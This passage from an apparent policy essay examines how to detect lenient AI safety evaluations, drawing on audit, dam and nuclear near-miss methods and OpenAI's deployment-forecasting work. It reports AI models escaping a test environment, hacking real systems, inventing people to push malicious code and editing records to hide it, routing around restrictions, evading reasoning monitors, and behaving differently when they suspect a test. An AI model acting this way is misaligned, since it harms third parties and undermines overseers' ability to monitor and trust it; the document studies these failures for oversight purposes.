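These rates don't represent all audits, because inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems. They also aren't rates of wrong opinions. A company's accounts can be accurate even if its auditor never checked them properly, just as an AI model can be safe even if its evaluator ran poor tests. This matters less for catching lenient evaluators than it would for counting bad accounts, because an inspector can compare a verdict with its evidence without knowing how things turned out. The inspector still has to check whether the errors tend to be lenient, since an auditor who is merely sloppy might be too harsh as often as too lenient.

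The system depends on firms not knowing which audits will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work after former staff had obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. If an AI developer or its verifier knew which test results a regulator would examine, they would probably make sure those results looked good.

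### How misleading are the delays?

The first mass downgrades of mortgage securities came about a year after the ratings. Set beside that, the other cases look quick.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Time since the certificate or audit | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumadinho | Collapse | 4 months | At least 10 months after the drainage warning |
| Ali Enterprises | Fire | 3 weeks | Perhaps 5 years of inspections |
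| Gujarat | Backchecks | About 10 days | Up to 13 years |
| US company audits | PCAOB inspection | Often about a year | Varies by firm |

The figures for the two disasters are nearly worthless as estimates of how long leniency goes undetected, because people know about these certificates only because a disaster followed soon after. Suppose inspectors wrongly pass 1,000 dams, each with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. About ten collapse in the first year, on average six months after the inspection. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that lenient inspectors get caught after about six months on average. The other 990 certificates still look fine, and at that rate it would take about 69 years for half of the dams to collapse.

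Renewals make the delay look even shorter. If inspectors certify a dam every year, any collapse will come less than a year after the latest certificate, however many years of lenient ones came before it. A headline saying the dam was "certified only months earlier" would therefore be true of any annually certified dam that failed.

The reported switch of calculation method is better evidence against the certificate than the collapse at Brumadinho, because a collapse can also be bad luck. The switch would be just as strong evidence if the dam were still standing.

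For the inspections, the delay before anyone decides to do backchecks matters more than the time a backcheck takes. A backcheck reveals a false reading in ten days, but in Gujarat it took 13 years for anyone to decide to do them. AI evaluation is new enough that regulators could avoid most of that delay by building in backchecks from the start.

### Pollution can be measured again

Engineers can check an auditor's work by measuring a chimney's emissions again ten days later. If the auditor's figures are consistently lower than theirs, they have reason to suspect underreporting. Nobody can measure the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a second evaluator can only offer another opinion, and may miss the same things as the first.

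But much of the evidence behind an AI safety verdict can be measured. Evaluators count how often a model completes a hacking task or how often a filter stops a dangerous request, and someone else can repeat those counts. This is in one respect easier than rechecking a factory's pollution, because a stored copy of a model stays the same between visits. It is harder, though, to ensure that a model doesn't behave differently when tested. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their cleaning equipment just for the day. The backcheckers avoided this problem by turning up unannounced, which may not work on a model that can recognise a test.

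Backchecks would change the incentive a great deal for the measurable part. With the earlier figures, an evaluator with $50 million at stake had reason to refuse only fees below $18,000, because only a catastrophe could expose it. If a regulator repeated a random fifth of its tests and could reliably spot a false result, c for each false result would be at least 20 per cent and the threshold would rise to $10 million. That somewhat overstates the gain, because one mismatch might be noise and the regulator would have to average over many results, as the researchers in Gujarat did. A bad backcheck would also probably cost an evaluator less than a catastrophe would. But even if exposure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would still be $1 million.

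Random assignment would be harder to copy. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, while very few organisations can test a frontier model properly. Developers would also object to giving an unfamiliar tester access, for security reasons that are sometimes genuine. Central payment looks more feasible. If Congress amended the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could collect the fees and assign the verifiers itself, much like the platform that Mathis and colleagues proposed for credit ratings. Even with only three or four verifiers, this would stop a developer from dropping the strict one.

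The PCAOB's method suits the final judgement about overall risk better than Gujarat's does, because it doesn't need a second measurement. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report already resembled a PCAOB inspection, since it faulted the published evidence while accepting the verdict. Unlike METR, PCAOB inspectors choose which files to open, and the audit firm can't refuse.

Accurate reports also need someone to act on them. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the Gujarat plants had its water or electricity cut off at least once for breaking the rules, so plants had reason to fear a truthful audit. AI developers seem to have had less to fear, since few of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's collection drew a proportionate public response.

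## Can incidents and near misses stand in for catastrophes?

In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems or tried to deceive real people while evaluators were testing them. None of these incidents came near the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, but they are real outcomes, and some are directly relevant to what developers had said about their models a few weeks earlier.

### Claude Mythos 5 before and after release

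Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners on 9 June. It reported in the system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and had once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. But Anthropic's monitoring of early use inside the company had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

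One outside warning came before the release, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Mythos 5 was more willing than earlier models to continue sabotaging research once testers had started the sabotage. Anthropic gave this finding little weight because the model had not started the sabotage itself.

Seven weeks after the release, UK AISI was testing how well several models could hack into a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately left the internet connected. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity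 to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because a general-purpose monitor had flagged unusual traffic. The team stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have taken the maintainer for part of the exercise. AISI investigated this possibility, as did Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the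 test. After about four, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 is the easiest part of the June assessment to score, because AISI later ran both models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8 per cent. The gap might be smaller in longer tests, since Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. Even so, the assessment's word "similar" looks badly wrong for this kind of task, though it may be right across the much wider range of behaviour that Anthropic had measured.

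Newer Claude models did far better in the same scenarios, with rates of 1 per cent or less. But they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of samples, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't think they can attribute the improvement to better alignment. In Anthropic's replica of a different incident, two of the newer models did much worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The two tests define failure differently, but the gap between 1 and 30 per cent for the newer models suggests that nobody should treat either figure as a model's true rate of misbehaviour.

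Anthropic seems to have missed the right test condition in June rather than been lenient. In September it said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI's test was unusual in a similar way, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed.

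But Anthropic seems to have already had better evidence in its records. During pre-release testing, a misconfiguration gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, where it uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found this only in late July, when it searched its old records. A diligent evaluator with the same access would presumably have read the transcript of this incident before vouching for the model's behaviour, so the June account was lenient.

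The June rating of catastrophic risk may have been right despite the incidents, because a model can attack a stranger's software project and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The incidents are good evidence against a claim about how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence against a claim about disasters. Even when Anthropic raised the rating in August, it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old one, "very low", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

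AISI had also judged the safety of the test itself. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier generations of models open internet access, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The incident therefore counts against both Anthropic, for being lenient about its model's behaviour, and AISI, for accepting a known risk for too long.

### OpenAI's escape and Anthropic's old records

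OpenAI's disclosure came first, on 21 July (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). A combination of its models, one of them already public, had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it noticed too. The escape refutes any claim that the environment could hold these models. It is harder to show that an assessor who made such a claim was too lenient, because nobody can test for a flaw that nobody knows about, although a careful assessor would have allowed for unknown flaws.

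The news led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own runs, where it found three incidents. One was Mythos 5's upload, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner over internet access. In the second, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. The first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident when they were searched in August. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other people's systems after it was unable to abort its task. The prompts had told all four models that they had no internet access, so the runs were not intended to test what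 the models would do with it.

Anthropic's first assessment of these incidents was too lenient. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. An incident report is also an assessment, and a developer can be lenient when it writes its own. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

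Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October) reported milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one case from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This looks most like a known risk that the company had accepted, since its system cards had already described models getting around restrictions to finish a task.

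| Incident | Who noticed | Delay | Likely fault in the earlier judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Apparently short | Untested condition |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | AISI's security team | 3 days | Leniency by Anthropic, accepted risk by AISI |
| Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in old records | Up to 7 months | Untested condition, plus unread evidence |
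| Actions on real websites | Anthropic | About 2 months for the police tip | Accepted risk |

### What a count of incidents leaves out

Public databases preserve dated descriptions of events like these, which can be compared with earlier assessments. Counts of their entries are much less useful, because one entry may cover many actions and another only the publication of a document. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the whole AISI affair, which involved 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs by models from two developers. The OECD monitor's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) was prompted by the publication of the August risk report, and an AI system wrote its summary.

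The databases also don't record exposure, meaning how much the models ran and in what conditions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs out of 141,000, or about one in 23,500. These rates differ by a factor of roughly 5,000, presumably because most of the 141,000 runs never reached the internet and they covered many models. Neither rate measures how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in ordinary work. The one-in-five figure is also less reliable because the runs weren't independent, since some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

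Developers that monitor more also record more incidents. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins because a competitor's announcement prompted it to look, and the fourth because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, without finding anything else as bad. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year, and one detects 80 per cent of them and the other 10 per cent. The first will report 16 and the second 2, so the developer that detects less will look eight times safer. A fair record would also have to include the searches that found nothing.

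Freedman and Hadfield complain that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and say no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. Both have long argued for licensed verifiers, so they have a stake in this, but they are right about the companies' internal tests. AISI did detect Mythos 5's misconduct without the developer's help, but only because it happened on AISI's own machines.

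Reporting laws could make the record less uneven. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

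California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and it resembles a clause in the FRONTIER Act. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

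On a plain reading, Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project would not have been reportable in California, because it injured nobody and the person it tried to deceive was a stranger. Opus 4.7 took data and deleted records, which might have given the EU a stronger case for requiring a report, if the testing exemption didn't apply. Neither law requires developers to report how much their models were running or the many times a safeguard worked. Reports under these laws will therefore cover the worst events but omit most of the near misses that could help estimate how often such events occur.

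Aviation has tried harder to collect near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots to report their own mistakes. Reporting usually gives them some protection from penalties, so they have less reason to keep quiet. But NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

### How nuclear regulators count near misses

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later nearly the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was close to full power, and about half its core melted.

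In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn more from events like the first one. An analyst starts with a model of the plant that sets out how a fault can lead to core damage and how often each safety system fails when needed. The analyst then marks whatever failed in the event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged.

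Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator fails to start 4 per cent of the time, and in 5 per cent of those cases the crew can't restore power before the core overheats. The conditional probability of core damage is then 0.04 × 0.05, or 1 in 500, so the event counts as 1/500 of a core-damage accident even though nothing was damaged.

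The NRC treats anything with a risk above one in a million as a precursor, and anything above one in a thousand as a significant precursor. It also covers periods when a safety system was broken but nothing else went wrong, multiplying the daily increase in risk by the number of days. AI has close equivalents. The Next Web describes an unintended access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it exposed Mythos Preview with its blocking biological filters off. No harm seems to have followed, but someone could have used the model dangerously during that time.

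To estimate the accident rate, the analyst adds up the conditional probabilities, c₁, c₂ and so on, for all the precursors in a period of T years:

expected accidents per year ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / T

The sum is valid if every accident must involve exactly one of the listed precursors. It is too high if the analyst counts two stages of the same sequence separately, and too low if accidents can happen without a listed precursor.

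### Twelve near misses at 1 in 500

Imagine that thirty AI models produce 12 near misses in a year, and that each had a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Then

12 × 1/500 = 0.024 expected catastrophes a year

which is one about every 42 years, or 0.08 per cent per model per year. An evaluator who had put the risk at 0.01 per cent per model would have expected 0.003 catastrophes a year, an eighth as many. Wald's test would need about 92 years on average to expose that error from catastrophes alone. The near misses point to it after one year.

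A count of 12 is compatible with a true average of about 6 to 21 near misses a year, which puts the expected number of catastrophes between 0.012 and 0.042. Even the bottom of that range is four times the evaluator's figure, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

The problem is that this estimate depends on the 1 in 500 chance that a near miss ends in catastrophe. If the evaluator argues that the chance was 1 in 4,000, the total falls to 0.003, exactly what it predicted. If a critic argues for 1 in 50, the total is 0.24, or a catastrophe about every four years. Counting near misses can't settle which of them is right, so an evaluator who can no longer be lenient about the overall risk directly can still choose a lenient conditional probability.

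Breaking that probability into steps leaves less room for this. For an attack like the one on the open-source project, the 1 in 500 might be the product of a 1 in 10 chance that monitoring misses it, a 1 in 5 chance that a human reviewer accepts the code, and a 1 in 10 chance that the damage then grows into a catastrophe. Researchers could measure the second step by giving reviewers disguised malicious code in a controlled trial. Anthropic has tried something like this for the first step by running its monitors on records of its own incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

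Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent understates the risk, because the same biased reasoning helped to cause the attack and to hide it. If monitoring misses half of such attacks rather than a tenth, the conditional probability rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, and the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.024 to 0.12 a year.

The last step is the hardest to measure because it depends on how mild failures relate to catastrophic ones. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That is a reason to doubt a very low figure for the reviewer, but a successful attack on one software project would still be far from a catastrophe.

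The NRC has a big advantage over an AI regulator because many of the failure rates in its models come from decades of tests on pumps, valves and generators at American plants. It also makes its own calculations and doesn't have to accept the plant owner's. An AI regulator could start making its own calculations fairly soon, by publishing a conditional probability of catastrophe for each type of near miss before anyone knows which developer will have the next one. The figures would be rough, but an evaluator couldn't adjust them to suit a client.

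Even a regulator with good models can take a warning too lightly. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but it let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC later estimated the associated risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, well above its threshold for a significant precursor.

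### Predicted and actual meltdowns

People have run nuclear reactors long enough to compare early risk estimates with what happened. The best-known estimate comes from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen produced for the NRC. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

Three Mile Island melted down when American plants had run for only about 430 reactor-years. At the rate in Rasmussen's study, the chance of a meltdown that early was roughly 2 per cent. The first precursor study, published in 1982, used events from 1969 to 1979, including Three Mile Island. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure for meltdowns. The industry's safety institute objected that this estimate was much too high.

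The later American record favours the industry. US plants have run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. The precursor study's rates would have produced about 8 to 20 in that time. But plants also improved their instruments, training and procedures after Three Mile Island, partly because of lessons from the near misses. The 1982 estimate may have been too high, or it may have been about right for plants as they were before those improvements. Over the whole period, one meltdown in nearly 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with Rasmussen's estimate, which implies about a 22 per cent chance of at least one.

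The worldwide record is worse. Commercial reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, and Rasmussen's rate implies about one meltdown in that time. Three major accidents have destroyed five reactor cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many if one is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
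| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The estimate looks clearly too optimistic if the record is counted as five independent failures, but the evidence is only suggestive if Fukushima counts as a single event. Including a few partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the count again. But Rasmussen's team had studied two American plants, so Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a full containment building, is hardly a fair test of their estimate.

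After half a century and 20,000 reactor-years, it is still debatable whether the field's most famous estimate was too low by a factor of five or about right for the plants it described. The three cores at Fukushima melted because one tsunami knocked out the emergency power for all of them. An estimate made one reactor at a time would not account for that shared cause. Copies of an AI model have even more in common than reactors on the same site, since a flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

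## Can assessments be checked against how models behave in ordinary use?

People send the most popular AI models billions of messages a day, and some of the replies contain minor failures, such as an invented fact or a false claim to have run a search. If an evaluator predicts before release how common these failures will be, anyone who can read the replies can score the prediction within days. The world's nuclear plants, by contrast, took almost 70 years to build up 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

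### Scoring a predicted rate

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a new model will lie about using a tool in 1 out of 100,000 conversations. After release, the developer checks a random 10 million conversations. The prediction implies about 100 cases, give or take 20 for chance, but the developer finds 400. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The true rate is probably between 3.6 and 4.4 in 100,000, so the evaluator understated it by a factor of about four.

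A standard way to score the prediction is to ask how surprising it makes the count. If the developer finds K cases in N conversations and the predicted rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. The prediction of 1 in 100,000 scores 4,705. A rival who had said 2 in 100,000 would score 4,528, and one who had said 4 in 100,000 would score 4,451. On average no prediction does better than the true rate, so an evaluator can't improve its expected score by shading its real opinion.

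The developer needs far fewer than ten million conversations. By the formula for Wald's sequential test, it would detect a fourfold understatement after an average of about 104,000 conversations, which would include roughly four cases. In the earlier example, where each failure was a catastrophe, four failures took 350 years.

The weak point of this check is counting the cases. Nobody can read 10 million conversations, so developers use another AI model, called a grader, to label them. If the grader wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 harmless conversations, it adds about 300 false cases, and an evaluator whose estimate looks too low may have been right. People can catch this error by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among the millions of conversations that the grader passed. The cases may also be related, since one persistent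 user could account for dozens.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts made before a model's release with its behaviour afterwards. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, the same grader checked real conversations with it. The project used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

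These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across several releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. But the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

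Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, seven were too high, and one was correct to one decimal place. Unbiased forecasts would produce at least this many low misses about 18 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of leniency. But the low forecasts also tended to miss by more than the high ones. The geometric mean of the ratio of actual to forecast rates was about 1.5, or 1.3 with calculator hacking excluded.

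Any leniency here seems to have come mostly from an engineering problem. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates, but some large errors remained. They suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

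An evaluator who had simply copied the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have done about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half. That comparison slightly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to look bad on behaviours selected for having changed. A fair scoring scheme would measure how much an evaluator improves on the previous model's rates, since otherwise it would reward evaluators for copying them.

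The simulation clearly outperformed one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the usual test in 7, barely more than expected from guessing.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The team acted honestly, but an evaluator with a client to please should have to submit its forecast to a third party before release and leave it unchanged.

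The forecast should also state which dates the count will cover. OpenAI counted from the 7th to the 21st day after release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, possibly because the company kept changing the instructions it gave the model.

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

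Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a tiny chance of answering it. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A test in which nothing went wrong can then show how close the model came. The method works as follows:

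1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, say 1,000 queries.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.
5. Convert back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

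The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line is straight.

Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a dangerous answer one time in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 gets one time in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore get a dangerous answer about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer could learn this from 1,000 queries without seeing any dangerous answers.

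Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test and tens of thousands of others to stand in for real use. Their forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve underestimated the worst query 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. When forecasting how many queries would routinely break the model, the extreme-value method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, because it greatly understated the extremes. Results were similar when the researchers gave a model 100,000 different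 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. An evaluator who chose the bell curve in good faith would have reported far too little risk.

The experiments tested whether a small sample can predict a larger one of the same kind, but not whether it can predict how models behave with real users, who may ask different things or adapt when a request fails. Most also measured the probability of one fixed answer, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings.

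The method would also have to extrapolate much further to cover catastrophes. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. With the earlier illustrative figures, a 0.04 per cent yearly risk spread over a billion interactions comes to one catastrophe in 2.5 trillion interactions. That is about seven orders of magnitude rarer than the rarest behaviour OpenAI expects to measure. The line would have to stay straight all the way to that rate, and ten points near one end would determine its slope.

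### Models that suspect a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 99 to 100 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Simulating use by replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested.

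Outside such replays, models have become very suspicious that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in those cases could mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

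A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes what the model does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs of such an effect. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's audits, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

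Models may behave better when they think they are being watched, and some experiments support this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

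OpenAI found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real situations was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

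An evaluator can't correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed adjustment, because the effect differs between models and may depend on what the model infers the test is about. This is tolerable for common behaviours, because evaluators can count how often they occur in real use. If tests suggest a cheating rate of 7 per cent and the rate in real use is 34 per cent, the count will reveal the error whatever caused it. But counting can't correct a forecast of something that almost never happens.

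Replaying old conversations doesn't solve the problem for severe failures either, because past users rarely gave a model the chance to cause one. Testers have to invent those situations, which brings back the clues that the model is being tested. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots even in ordinary work, because their actions change files and websites. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the responses to those actions. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating model had the original code, past records and read-only access to networks, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

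### Do mild failures predict severe ones?

Good forecasts of invented facts are useful for this purpose only if they are evidence of good judgement about catastrophes. Catastrophes are much rarer and much more severe than invented facts, and there is better evidence about rarity than about severity.

Jones and colleagues show that forecasts can stay accurate when the same behaviour becomes rarer. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 are also mildly encouraging. Forecasts for the ten least common behaviours were off by a median factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the ten most common. But even the least common behaviour occurred about twice in 100,000 replies. An accurate forecast for one behaviour also gave little assurance about others, since the same method predicted the rate of violent wrongdoing exactly but was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking.

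How well an assessment predicts mild failures is probably some guide to how well it predicts severe ones. An evaluator who wants to please a client, or who doesn't read the transcripts, will probably be lenient about both mild and severe risks. Some mild and severe failures may also share a cause. For example, a model that gets around a small restriction to finish its task may be more likely to get around an important one.

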